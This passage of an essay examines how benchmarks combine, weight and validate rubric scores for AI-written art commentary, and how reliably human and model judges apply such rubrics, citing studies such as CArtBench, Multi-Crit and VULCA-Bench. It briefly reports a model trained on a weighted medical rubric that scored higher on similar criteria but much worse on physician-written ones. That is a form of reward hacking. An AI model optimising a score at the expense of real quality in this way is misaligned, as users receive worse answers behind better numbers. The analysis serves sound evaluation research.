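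A gate that checks only for errors also passes commentaries that contain few claims. Commentary B passes because it never mentions a period, and an empty commentary would pass too. Cautious, uninformative texts must therefore receive low scores in the ratings after the gate.

### Softer gates and unreliable ones

An author who finds a zero too harsh can cap the score instead. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, caps a solution that lacks an essential property at a value such as 0.60 and gives zero only for violations that nothing could justify. With a cap of 3.0 on the mean level, the excellent essay with the wrong dynasty would drop from 4.2 to 3.0. Commentary A would stay at 3.0, so two texts with the same mistake would get the same score despite a large difference in quality.

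Another solution is to report two results. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, ranks models by the weighted share of criteria they meet and separately reports how often an answer meets all of them. The first figure distinguishes an answer with one mistake from one with twenty, and the second shows how often a professional could use the answer as it stands.

Gates also magnify judging errors. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of satisfied Must-Right criteria as failed, about 8% of descriptions that satisfy all four will get a zero. With a plain average, the same errors would lower the score only slightly.

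In the Heidelberg course, each of the three exams had a reliability above 0.75, but the kappa between the combined pass/fail decisions and the students' estimated true competence was only 0.49. Möltner and colleagues attribute this partly to how few students failed any exam (7 of 147). The individual exams also had low kappas, so combining them wasn't the only cause.

If a gate uses a scale, someone also has to choose the cut-off. Ho, O’Malley and Vahid Roudsari (2025), in *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, cite a dental exam where raising the pass mark from 50% to 54.6% reduced the pass rate from 100% to 80%. For the plum painting, requiring level 2 on historical accuracy fails only A, while requiring level 4 also fails B.

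### Does the ranking depend on the weights?

Compensatory rules need weights, and equal weights are also a choice. The two plum commentaries differ only on symbolism, where A scores two levels higher, and historical accuracy, where B scores two levels higher, so the dimension with the larger weight determines which commentary leads. A change in weights can put the leading text behind unless it scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

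Researchers can test how much a ranking of models depends on the weights by recalculating it with different ones. *CArtBench* did this for the composite of four similarity metrics in its appreciation task. The researchers tried equal weights, small changes to the usual weights, and 8,000 sets drawn uniformly at random from all possible weights. Even with the random sets, the new rankings had a median rank correlation of 0.964 with the original. The human writers were always first and Gemini 2.5 Flash always last.

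*CArtBench* also incorrectly reports that the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, kept its lead over the other models in every test. With the human writers in first place, a model that always led the rest would have an average rank of exactly 2, but the paper's table gives Qwen2.5-VL-72B an average of 2.40 for those 8,000 sets.

The top two models can swap places because Qwen3-VL-235B scores slightly worse than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on three of the metrics but better on CIDEr (0.223 against 0.205). When CIDEr has more than half of the total weight, as it does in about one in eight of the random sets, Qwen2.5-VL-72B loses its lead however the rest is divided. The check with random weights therefore supports the broad order of the models but not Qwen2.5-VL-72B's narrow lead of 0.261 to 0.258 under the usual weights. It doesn't cover the experts' ratings in the reinterpretation task.

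Other benchmarks test more systematically whether changing the weights changes the ranking. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tripled the weight of one category of criteria at a time, and no model moved by more than one place. *DSAEval* (2026), on data analysis, tried all 66 ways of dividing the weight among three scores in steps of 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in 60 of them, and MiMo-V2-Pro came first in the six that gave the most weight to code. Reporting this is useful because it shows readers who care mainly about code that a different model ranks first for them.

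A model that is strong on every criterion will rank first under nearly any weights, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the weights are right. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* suggests asking a panel of experts how essential each criterion is and checking whether the weights follow the same order.

Better weights may not help much if the criteria are poor. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent improvement from changing the weights or from averaging within groups before combining them. However, it compared only ways of averaging and did not test gates.

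The rule for combining sub-scores can matter more when developers train a model on the combined score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a small model trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the same kind but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. When the researchers grouped the training criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of that loss.

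### Publishing the profile

No single way of combining scores suits every reader, so a benchmark should publish the score for each dimension beside any total. School and professional tests often do this. A teaching module from NCME (2025), an American educational measurement association, shows a sample report for a trainee teacher with the total at the top and the points for reading, mathematics, social studies and science below.

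In *CArtBench*'s reinterpretation task, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same average over all five dimensions, at 3.73 and 3.72. Their profiles look different:

| | Qwen3-VL-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the gate | 88.0% | 70.7% |
| Novelty | 3.53 | 3.29 |
| Coherence | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| Use of evidence | 3.84 | 3.77 |
| Elaboration | 3.85 | 3.98 |
| Insight | 3.55 | 3.61 |

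The Gemini texts that passed the gate got slightly higher ratings for coherence and elaboration, but Gemini failed the gate more than twice as often. A museum that wants polished drafts for a curator to check might accept the higher failure rate, but one that publishes automatically should not. With the profile of sub-scores, each museum can apply its own weights or gate without repeating the judging.

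Scores for single dimensions are usually less certain than a total because each draws on fewer judgments. The intervals for these two models overlap on all five dimensions, so the profile is more useful for finding possible differences than for deciding which model is better on each dimension. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a study of how language models change their tone, addresses similar uncertainty by reporting which parts of its ranking hold under other scoring rules. The top four models stay the same under every combined score tested, but the order within the top three depends on the weights.

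## Do human and model judges apply a rubric consistently?

Every total score and profile of sub-scores is based on a judge's verdicts on a commentary. If another judge would have given different verdicts, the results depend partly on who judged.

### How often experts agree

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with written answers in law and finance, where nobody has to interpret a picture. Qualified professionals wrote 19,356 yes-or-no criteria for its 1,100 tasks. They followed rules much like Xpertbench's, and each criterion had to be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. When other experts reviewed the criteria, they accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed.

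Two experts marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks, and their verdicts agreed at a kappa of 0.59. If they marked about half of the criteria as met, that kappa means they disagreed on roughly one in five, or three or four per answer. Experts can evidently approve of a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

Three judge models marked the same answers. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, but they may not make the same mistakes as experts. The kappas could be equal even if two lawyers differ mainly on hard questions while a model misses points that any lawyer would see.

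### Why people disagree

Kappa counts disagreements without explaining them. Here are four possible causes, with invented examples of two curators scoring the plum commentaries:

| Cause | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | One curator counts "masterly" as a remark on technique, and the other wants a described brushstroke | Rewriting the criterion |
| Differing severity | Both notice the wrong dynasty in A, but one calls it a serious error and the other a minor one | Training with scored examples |
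| Slips | One curator reads past the word "Tang" | A second reading or a second rater |
| Differences of interpretation | One curator accepts resilience as the plum's meaning here, and the other thinks the lone branch is about solitude | Accepting every well-supported reading |

Rewriting the rubric works best when raters disagree because its wording is vague. It can also reduce differences in how severely they score if the rubric lists which errors count as serious. Training helps with both problems, because raters discover that they have understood a rubric level differently. Neither rewriting nor training does much to prevent slips.

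Training can also teach every rater to prefer the same interpretation. That would raise agreement but make the rubric worse, because the second curator's view may be as well supported as the first's.

A study of exam marking shows how much a marker's severity can matter. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), two faculty members re-marked 72 handwritten answers that a course examiner had already marked. All three used the same rubric, with 291 marks to award in total. Quadratic kappas between pairs of markers ranged from 0.50 to 0.59. The two faculty members had the highest kappa as a pair but gave identical marks on only 19.6% of the criteria, partly because marks could differ by as little as 0.05.

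The researchers also tested models that read the scanned pages. Without training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed with the examiner at 0.60, slightly better than the two faculty members did. After training on 1,483 of the examiner's other marks, it reached 0.73, and its share of exact matches rose from 28.5% to 60.8%. It probably learned how strictly this examiner marks, rather than coming to understand the subjects better than the faculty members. Scored examples could bring human raters closer to a shared standard in the same way, but would also pass on any mistakes in it.

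There is less direct evidence on training people. Tonmoy and colleagues cite a 2007 review that links human agreement to specific rubrics and rater training. In *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the nine graduate students who labeled the data first labeled 20 practice examples alone, then discussed them until they agreed. Afterwards, their average kappa was 0.72 on open-ended answers about images. Without a figure from before the discussion, readers can't tell how much the training helped. The students also had an easier task than most raters, because they only had to choose the better of two answers on one criterion at a time.

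### Judges that have to see the picture

A judge of commentary on images can misread the image as well as the text. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), three model judges used a 1-to-5 scale to score 5,717 answers to questions about images. The questions covered 14 tasks, including judging aesthetics, describing photographs, reading charts and solving mathematics problems. The judges gave the same score as a human annotator 32% to 34% of the time and came within one point 70% to 76% of the time.

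The researchers used *conformal prediction*, which turns a single score into a range. The method has three steps:

1. Record how probable the judge model considers each of the five scores, instead of only the score it chooses.
2. On a random half of the answers, fit a function that predicts the human score from these probabilities, and measure how far off its predictions are.
3. On the other half, put a range around each prediction that is wide enough to contain the human score about 90% of the time.

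A narrow range means that the judge's score is informative. The widest possible range is 4, the distance from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small model that its developers trained as a judge:

| Task | Correlation with human scores | Within one level | Average width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (aesthetics) | 0.40 | 88% | 2.08 |
| WIT (general knowledge) | 0.16 | 79% | 2.38 |
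| ChartQA (charts) | 0.51 | 73% | 3.08 |
| DiffusionDB (AI-generated images) | 0.09 | 57% | 3.41 |
| InfographicsVQA (infographics) | 0.41 | 69% | 3.50 |

The claim in the title is based mainly on the results for charts. ChartQA has the highest correlation of the 14 tasks, so the judge is relatively good at ranking answers. But the range covers 77% of the scale, so a single score is weak evidence of an answer's quality. WIT has a low correlation and a fairly narrow range.

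"Can rank" overstates the judge's ability, however. With a correlation of 0.51, the judge will still put many pairs of answers in the wrong order, and it did worse on the other 13 tasks. The contrast between tasks may also arise partly because human scores vary more on some tasks than on others. If nearly every answer to a task deserves a 4, no judge can rank the answers well, but a narrow range around 4 will contain most of the human scores.

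Aesthetics had the narrowest range, but its width of 2.08 is 52% of the scale, enough to stretch from 2.5 to almost 4.6. (The abstract gives about 40%, apparently because it divides by 5 instead of 4.) The judge was also scoring answers to questions about images, which may be much easier to assess than art commentary such as a curator's essay.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the human scores. Only one person scored each answer, so a wide range can reflect that person's mistakes and preferences as well as the judge's errors. On a separate set of image captions, where each human score was an average across several people, LLaVA-Critic's average range was only 0.68 wide and its correlation was 0.91. Captions are also a simpler task, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better labels. Good labels don't make up for a poor judge either, since Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B had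 a correlation of only 0.13 on the same captions.

All three judges also scored too close to the middle of the scale. On average, they scored answers that people had rated 1 too high by 0.9 to 2.0 levels, and answers that people had rated 5 too low by 0.7 to 1.0 levels. Some of this is unavoidable, because a judge can only err upwards on a 1 and downwards on a 5. Still, an error of nearly two levels would make very weak commentary look average.

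### Planted errors

Another way to test a judge is to put a known error into a good text and see whether the score changes. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) did this with answers to questions about images in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers and then versions with one error each, and people checked them. That left 1,253 answers with a real error and 473 with a harmless change, such as a paraphrase.

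The errors included a labrador in place of a dalmatian, a book on top of a table instead of under it, and a statue that wasn't in the picture. Others concerned meaning, such as calling a kimono a sari or a contemplative man bored. Four judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, scored the original and the altered answers separately. A perfect judge would score 0% in the middle column of this table and 100% in the last:

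| What the judge received | Score unchanged after a real error | Score unchanged after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 32–44% | 43–50% |
| A general rubric | 37–48% | 42–48% |
| A list of dimensions | 25–33% | 26–43% |
| Dimensions, each with a rubric | 25–38% | 26–46% |

All four judges missed slightly more errors with the general rubric than without it. Scoring named dimensions, such as visual grounding and completeness, seemed to help a good deal. Adding a rubric for each dimension made little difference for three of the judges, and the fourth did worse.

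But the last column is a reason to doubt that naming dimensions helps. With plain instructions, Gemini changed its score after 68% of the real errors and 57% of the harmless edits. With named dimensions, those figures rose to 72% and 64%. Gemini became more likely to change its score in both cases, and the gap between real errors and harmless edits shrank from 11 percentage points to 8.

The scoring method explains part of this. Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed only if the score stayed the same on every relevant dimension. Any change, even to a higher score, counted as detecting the error, so a judge with several scores to give had more chances to change one by accident. The judges may therefore have overlooked more errors than the middle column suggests.

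Judges did better when they saw the original and the faulty answer side by side, failing to choose the original in only 12% to 23% of cases. This is stronger evidence because the judge had to prefer the right text. However, judges usually picked a winner even when the edit was harmless, calling the two texts equally good in no more than 23% of cases.

When judges scored one answer at a time, they had the most trouble catching errors that changed visible details or the meaning of a scene. These errors matter most in art commentary, and they don't make a text less fluent. Checking the judge's written explanation isn't a reliable way to catch missed errors either. Gemini's explanations sometimes mentioned an error that hadn't affected the score, but counting those cases as detections improved the results only slightly.

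### The halo effect

Even a judge that notices an error may let it affect scores for unrelated criteria, which is an example of the halo effect. A curator annoyed by the wrong dynasty in commentary A might also mark down its account of symbolism, although the date has no bearing on whether plum blossom stands for resilience. A curator who likes B's smooth prose might give it credit for technique that it doesn't describe. Rao and Callison-Burch note that psychologists were documenting this effect in human ratings as early as 1920.

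The halo effect is hard to detect in ordinary scores, because high correlations between dimensions, like those in VISTA-Bench, may reflect real ability, the halo effect, or both. A better test uses pairs of texts in which each is better than the other on some criteria.

*Multi-Crit* contains 206 such pairs of open-ended answers about images. For example, one answer may be more vivid while the other has fewer factual errors. The judges had to choose the better answer on one criterion per request: completeness, visual grounding, factual accuracy, expressiveness or clarity.

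| Judge | Correct on a single criterion | Correct on all criteria for a pair | Named different winners when people did | Resolved both sides of a conflict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 32.8% | 64.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 31.4% | 66.0% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 28.8% | 66.5% | 37.9% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 8.4% |

The low figures in the second column follow almost entirely from those in the first. Each pair has 3.3 criteria on average. A judge that is right on 69.7% of criteria, with independent errors, would get every criterion right on about 30% of pairs, close to o4-mini's 32.8%.

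The third column is better evidence of a halo. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three criteria would name different winners 75% of the time. On the pairs where people had named different winners for different criteria, the best judges did so only about two thirds of the time. On the other third, they gave all the criteria to the same answer, so their verdicts were more alike than they should have been. Sending each criterion separately evidently doesn't remove the effect, because the judge can form the same overall impression every time it reads the two texts.

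The clearest example is UnifiedReward-7B, a small model trained to judge overall quality, which almost always preferred the same answer on every criterion. Random guessing would have resolved 25% of the conflicts correctly, three times as many as the model did.

Xiong and colleagues chose difficult pairs. They dropped pairs when three strong models agreed on which answer was better overall, and mostly kept pairs with conflicting criteria. Judges probably do better on ordinary commentaries. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging each criterion separately.

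No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate on factual errors (75.7%) but reached only 58.6% on expressiveness, where GPT-4o led with 76.2%. A single figure for each judge's agreement with people would not show these differences.

### The same judge on another run

A judge model can also mark the same criterion differently when it repeats the task. Tonmoy and colleagues had three trained models mark the 291 exam criteria five times each, with some randomness in their word choice.

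| Model | Intraclass correlation | Same mark in all five runs | Average spread of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.874 | 49.8% | 0.25 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.862 | 36.4% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.790 | 41.9% | 0.32 |

The spread is the standard deviation of a criterion's five marks. By the first measure, the models look fairly reliable. By the second, they changed the mark at least once on 50% to 64% of the criteria. Both can be true because the intraclass correlation compares the changes between runs with the differences between criteria. Suppose a judge marks four criteria twice:

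| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Second run | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

The intraclass correlation is 0.98 even though every mark changed, because each changed by only a quarter of a point, while the marks for different criteria are about a point apart.

The exam's design probably raised its correlations. Some criteria were worth half a mark and others up to four, so marks would have varied widely across criteria even if every student had written equally well. On a rubric that scores every dimension from 1 to 5, the same disagreement between judges could produce a lower correlation.

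The right measure of consistency depends on how the scores are used. Small changes in score largely cancel out when a benchmark averages hundreds of commentaries, but they matter for a student who receives a single mark or a commentary that scores just above a gate.

Developers can reduce the problem by having the model always choose its most probable next word, which Tonmoy and colleagues recommend for reported marks. This makes a mark repeatable but not more accurate. If a model assigns nearly equal probability to a 2 and a 3, it will give the same mark each time, which hides how close the two were. Some commercial models also don't offer the setting. Developers can instead run the judge several times and keep the most common verdict, but the benefits vary. On *Multi-Crit*, this raised the share of pairs for which o4-mini judged every criterion correctly from 32.8% to 37.1%, while most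 other judges improved less consistently.

### Matching expert ratings

A judge can give the same work the same score every time and still disagree with experts. In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of scoring AI-generated songs on five qualities, including memorability and how naturally the singer breathes and phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the rubric but no special training. MuseCritic, a much smaller model, was trained on the average expert ratings of 2,199 songs. Both models wrote a critique of each song before scoring it.

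On 200 other songs, Gemini's mean squared error was 1.31 and MuseCritic's was 0.23, or typical errors of about 1.1 and 0.5 levels on a five-level scale. Gemini's typical error was largest for singing, at 1.4 levels. Its critiques were still coherent, so a sensible explanation is little evidence that the accompanying score is right.

Correcting Gemini's scores for harshness or leniency wouldn't have brought them into close agreement with the experts' ratings. Its correlations with the experts averaged 0.57, so even the best straight-line adjustment would leave about two thirds of the variation in expert ratings unexplained. For MuseCritic, whose correlations averaged 0.91, about 18% would be unexplained.

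Writing critiques seems to have mattered much less than learning from expert ratings. A model that learned from the same ratings but wrote no critique had an error of 0.29. The advantage of training may also be narrow. On 733 pairs of songs from a different collection, MuseCritic predicted which one listeners preferred 71.4% of the time, barely more often than an earlier model without critiques (70.8%). Scoring a song also differs from scoring commentary on one, so these results are a reason to test an untrained judge of commentary but don't prove that it will fail.

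### Do more judges help?

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judge models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several judges. They took 84 verdicts on which Jev, a classifier that chooses among permitted answers without writing an explanation, was confidently wrong, and had language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best one.

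Kumar and colleagues found a similar result with images. When they combined information from all three judges, the average range was 3.14 wide, compared with 2.85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

Agreement between judge models is weak evidence that their scores are right. On essays by language learners, the judges in the Jev study had an average quadratic kappa of 0.38 with each other but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A second judge family is more useful for showing when a result depends on the judge, as it did for the photo critiques.

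### A protocol for testing judges

A benchmark team can run these checks together on a sample of perhaps 100 commentaries, which is enough to estimate an agreement rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. The sample should include weak and strong commentaries by several writers, and none of them should have been used to train or adjust the judge.

1. Have at least two experts score every commentary on every dimension without seeing each other's scores. They can discuss their disagreements afterwards and sort them into vague wording, severity, slips and interpretation. The team should keep the original scores, because those from after the discussion will make the experts look more consistent than they are.

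2. Report agreement separately for each dimension, first between the experts and then between each expert and the judge model. For a scale, this means the share of identical levels, a weighted kappa with its weights, and the average gap, which shows whether one rater is harsher than another. The number of levels belongs in the report too.

3. Run the judge model five times with the settings that the benchmark will use. Report how often the level stays the same as well as the intraclass correlation, and check whether the ranking of the models under test changes between runs.

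4. Repeat the scoring with a judge from a different developer, ideally one whose models aren't among those being tested. If the two judges rank the models differently, publish both rankings. If they agree with each other but not with the experts, the experts should reread those commentaries before anyone trusts the judges.

5. Plant errors in good commentaries, one at a time, and make harmless edits to others. A real error should lower the score on the dimension it affects, and a harmless edit should change nothing.

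The planted errors also test for a halo effect. Changing "Tang" to "Yuan" in commentary A should raise its score for historical accuracy and leave the other four scores unchanged. If its score for symbolism also rises, the date is influencing the judge's score for a quality that hasn't changed. The same test works for human raters if no rater sees both versions.

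## Do the scores measure expertise?

A judge model can apply a rubric consistently, and much as experts do, even when the rubric rewards length or polish. Agreement between judges can't reveal this flaw, because they all follow the same instructions. A benchmark team has to compare the scores with something outside the rubric to find out whether a high score means expertise.

### Two ways to miss the quality

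*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two threats to construct validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, a test leaves out part of the quality it is taken to measure. The four-field template for the plum painting has no field for technique, so it has this fault if anyone reads its total as a measure of art criticism. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score depends partly on something outside the quality. A judge introduces this variance by giving commentary B an extra level for depth because it reads smoothly.

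Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Clues in the wording of the *EXACT* questions made them too easy, because models could pick the coach's comment without watching the video. Requiring commentaries in English would make an art history test too hard for a curator who writes better in Chinese.

Whether something is irrelevant depends on what the score is meant to measure. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American teachers call "mathematical power", a broader quality. Similarly, good prose is irrelevant to a score for knowledge of Yuan painting but belongs in a score for criticism. Messick therefore treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. For example, VULCA-Bench's coverage rate can be valid as a rough count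 of topics but not as a measure of good criticism.

Correlations can help show what a score measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard requirements. Measures of the same ability should correlate with each other (*convergent validity*), and the correlations should separate that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). If scores for depth of interpretation correlated at 0.9 with word count and at 0.4 with curators' own ratings of depth, the rubric would be measuring mostly length.

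### How often benchmark designers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded what each one did:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
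| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used a judge model for at least some scores | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Of the definitions, 47.8% were for abilities that have no agreed definition, and "expertise in art criticism" surely has none either.

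The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 after a correction for chance. The review also left out benchmarks that need audio or video, and it missed those that companies released without peer review. It therefore can't show how often designers of commentary benchmarks check validity, but it gives little reason to assume that they do.

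Bean and colleagues recommend studying the errors behind low scores. If commentaries with low depth scores are shallow, the score probably measures depth, but if most of them lack a required heading, the benchmark is measuring the ability to follow a format.

### Three tiers for scoring art critiques

VULCA-Bench left the fuller scoring of critiques to a companion study, *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which compared its scores with expert ratings. In that study, 15 models wrote critiques of 294 artworks from six traditions. They wrote in both Chinese and English and had to cover VULCA-Bench's five levels, from visual perception to philosophical aesthetics.

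In the first tier, a program calculates four scores without a judge:

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Dimension coverage | Share of the tradition's dimensions for which a keyword appears |
| Cultural alignment | Similarity between the critique's words and a list of terms for that culture |
| Critique depth | 1/15 for a keyword from the first level, 2/15 for the second, and so on up to 5/15 for the fifth |
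| Linguistic quality | min(1, characters ÷ 2,000) × sentences ÷ (sentences + 3) |

The program then converts each result to a range from 1 to 5.

A commentary can score well on these formulas without showing expertise. Suppose the keyword lists for the first four levels include "branch", "ink", "resilience" and "dynasty". Commentary A would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15 = 0.67 for depth, or 3.7 out of 5, and "Tang dynasty" would score the same as "Yuan dynasty". For linguistic quality, any text of 2,000 characters in 17 sentences would score 4.4 out of 5, even if it repeated one sentence 17 times.

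In the second tier, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compares each critique with an expert's critique of the same artwork and rates it from 1 to 5 on coverage, cultural alignment, depth, accuracy and quality of writing. The total is the mean of the five ratings.

The third tier is *calibration*, which adjusts the judge's total to match the scale that human experts use. Experts scored a separate set of 450 critiques on the same five dimensions. Yu and colleagues fitted the adjustment on 295 of these and tested it on the other 155.

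The study concludes that keyword scores and judge scores measure different things, and that one calibrated judge is more reliable than keywords or the average of two judges. It also concludes that models are weaker at interpretation than at description, and that critiques of Western art score higher. Some of these conclusions have much stronger evidence than others.

### How well the experts agreed

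Two experts independently scored each of 299 critiques. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.54 for coverage and quality of writing, but only 0.35 for cultural alignment, depth and accuracy. The human scores are therefore least reliable as a standard for the qualities most related to expertise.

Yu and colleagues see the lower figure as a sign that deeper interpretation is inherently subjective. That is plausible for depth, since two curators may reasonably differ over how deep an interpretation of the plum is, but less so for accuracy, because curators shouldn't disagree about whether a Yuan painting dates from the Tang dynasty. Perhaps the experts differed in how well they knew certain traditions, or in how they understood the levels. Separate kappas for the three dimensions would help show whether the disagreement was about interpretation.

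### Keywords against the judge

Dimension coverage correlated moderately with the human scores (0.53), but its intraclass correlation with the judge's scores was only 0.02. The study presents this near-zero agreement as evidence that keywords and the judge measure different constructs.

The two figures measure different things. The 0.02 measures absolute agreement, which also drops when one set of scores is consistently higher. In an earlier version of the paper, coverage averaged 4.12 from keywords and 3.27 from the judge, a gap of 0.85. If both methods ranked every critique identically and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, that gap alone would reduce the intraclass correlation to 0.20. So a very low value can come partly from different scales. An ordinary correlation between the keyword scores and the judge's scores would be better evidence.

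The conclusion is probably right anyway, because a judge might detect a wrong dynasty and a keyword search can't. But that doesn't mean the judge's scores match experts' scores better. In the February 2026 version, the judge's rank correlation with the human scores is about 0.45, compared with 0.53 for keywords, though the comparison is rough because these are different types of correlation.

An earlier version gave a much higher rank correlation of 0.76 for the judge, and 0.81 for BERTScore. Yu and colleagues rejected BERTScore partly because it needs an expert's text for comparison, but their judge had one too, so this was a poor reason to prefer the judge. A better reason is that the judge scores five dimensions separately.

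### When two judges disagree

Yu and colleagues also tried two judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The intraclass correlation between the judges' scores on the same 150 critiques was −0.50. The researchers attributed this to incompatible scales and decided to use Claude alone.

Different scales can't be the whole explanation. If one judge is always harsher, the intraclass correlation moves towards zero but stays positive. With two judges, it becomes negative only when critiques that one judge scores higher tend to get lower scores from the other. For example:

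| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A harsher judge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A judge with the opposite preference | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The first judge's intraclass correlation is 0.67 with the harsher judge but negative with the judge who has the opposite preferences. Claude and GPT-5 seem to have disagreed about which critiques were better, not just about how generously to score them.

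Averaging Claude's and GPT-5's scores would have been a poor solution because opposite preferences cancel out, but removing GPT-5 only hides the disagreement. Either model may be right, or both may be poor judges of art criticism. To find out, the researchers could have compared both models' scores with the experts' scores on the same critiques.

According to the earlier version, the researchers chose Claude as the judge after considering how steadily each candidate separated the critiques, whether it showed a consistent gap between cultures, and whether it favored its own writing. The reasons given don't include agreement with experts. The gap between cultures is also one of the study's findings, so using it to choose the judge is partly circular.

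The paper's description of Claude as the strictest of eight judges is also doubtful. In a check on ten critiques, Claude averaged 3.42 and GPT-5 averaged 4.09, but on the 150 critiques, Claude averaged 3.80 and GPT-5 only 3.05.

In the test for favoritism, three other models each scored their own critiques and those of the other two. On average, they scored their own work 0.05 points higher, which the earlier version calls negligible. But the average is small because large differences cancel out. GPT-4o scored its own critiques 0.35 points higher and Qwen3-VL-235B 0.33 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored its own 0.53 points lower.

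### What calibration can fix

The calibration formula is

calibrated score = 1 + 4 × σ(*a* × judge's score + *b*),

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers choose *a* and *b* so that the results come as close as possible to the human scores. If *a* were 1 and *b* were −3.5, for example, a judge's score of 4 would become 3.5 and a 3 would become 2.5. This would suit a judge who is half a level too lenient.

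On the 155 test critiques, calibration reduced the judge's average error by 1.7%, from 0.454 to 0.446. The calibrated judge was still off by almost half a level on average, so the label "human-calibrated" is weak evidence that its scores closely match those of experts.

Calibration can correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient, but not one that ranks the critiques wrongly, because the formula never changes their order when *a* is positive. If the judge scores B above A and the experts prefer A, B still scores higher after calibration. The rank correlation therefore stays at about 0.45.

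The earlier version used isotonic regression, which can fit any rising series of steps instead of one smooth curve. It reduced the error on new critiques by 5.2%, but the researchers also divided the critiques differently between fitting and testing, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The error fell by 47.6% on the critiques used to fit the curve, but a flexible curve can adapt to chance differences in those critiques, so readers should ask for the result on new ones.

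A single curve also can't correct a judge who is too harsh on one tradition and too lenient on another. In the earlier version, calibration made the judge's scores about 6% less accurate for Islamic art and for Indian art.

Calibration affects only the total score. The scores for single dimensions are the judge's uncalibrated scores, including the depth scores behind the conclusion that models are weak at interpretation. That conclusion is plausible, because coverage in VULCA-Bench's keyword test was also much lower on the upper three levels. But a low average for depth could also mean that the judge is stricter about depth than about writing. Expert scores for the same models' critiques on both dimensions would help distinguish these explanations.

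### Why critiques of Western art scored higher

Critiques of Western art scored about 0.39 points higher, and the difference appeared for 13 of the 15 models. The models wrote the critiques and Claude scored them, so the gap could come from either the writing or the scoring. The paper mistakenly says that the 13 models assigned the higher scores.

The models may simply know more about Western art. The earlier version, in which the overall gap between Chinese and Western art was smaller, has some evidence for this. The gap in that version was largest for accuracy (0.39 points) and smallest for quality of writing (0.12 points), as one would expect if the models wrote equally well about both but made more mistakes about Chinese art.

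The same pattern could appear if Claude judges commentary on Chinese art less accurately. If Claude doesn't recognize that a remark about a Chinese brush technique is correct, it may score the remark as vague or wrong. The expert's text helps Claude score the remark only if the expert made the same point.

In the earlier version's test on 150 critiques, Claude scored critiques of Western art 0.21 points higher than those of Chinese art, while the second judge, GPT-5, had a gap of only 0.01. The researchers correctly say that GPT-5's result does not contradict Claude's, but it offers almost no support for a Western advantage, which is a reason for caution.

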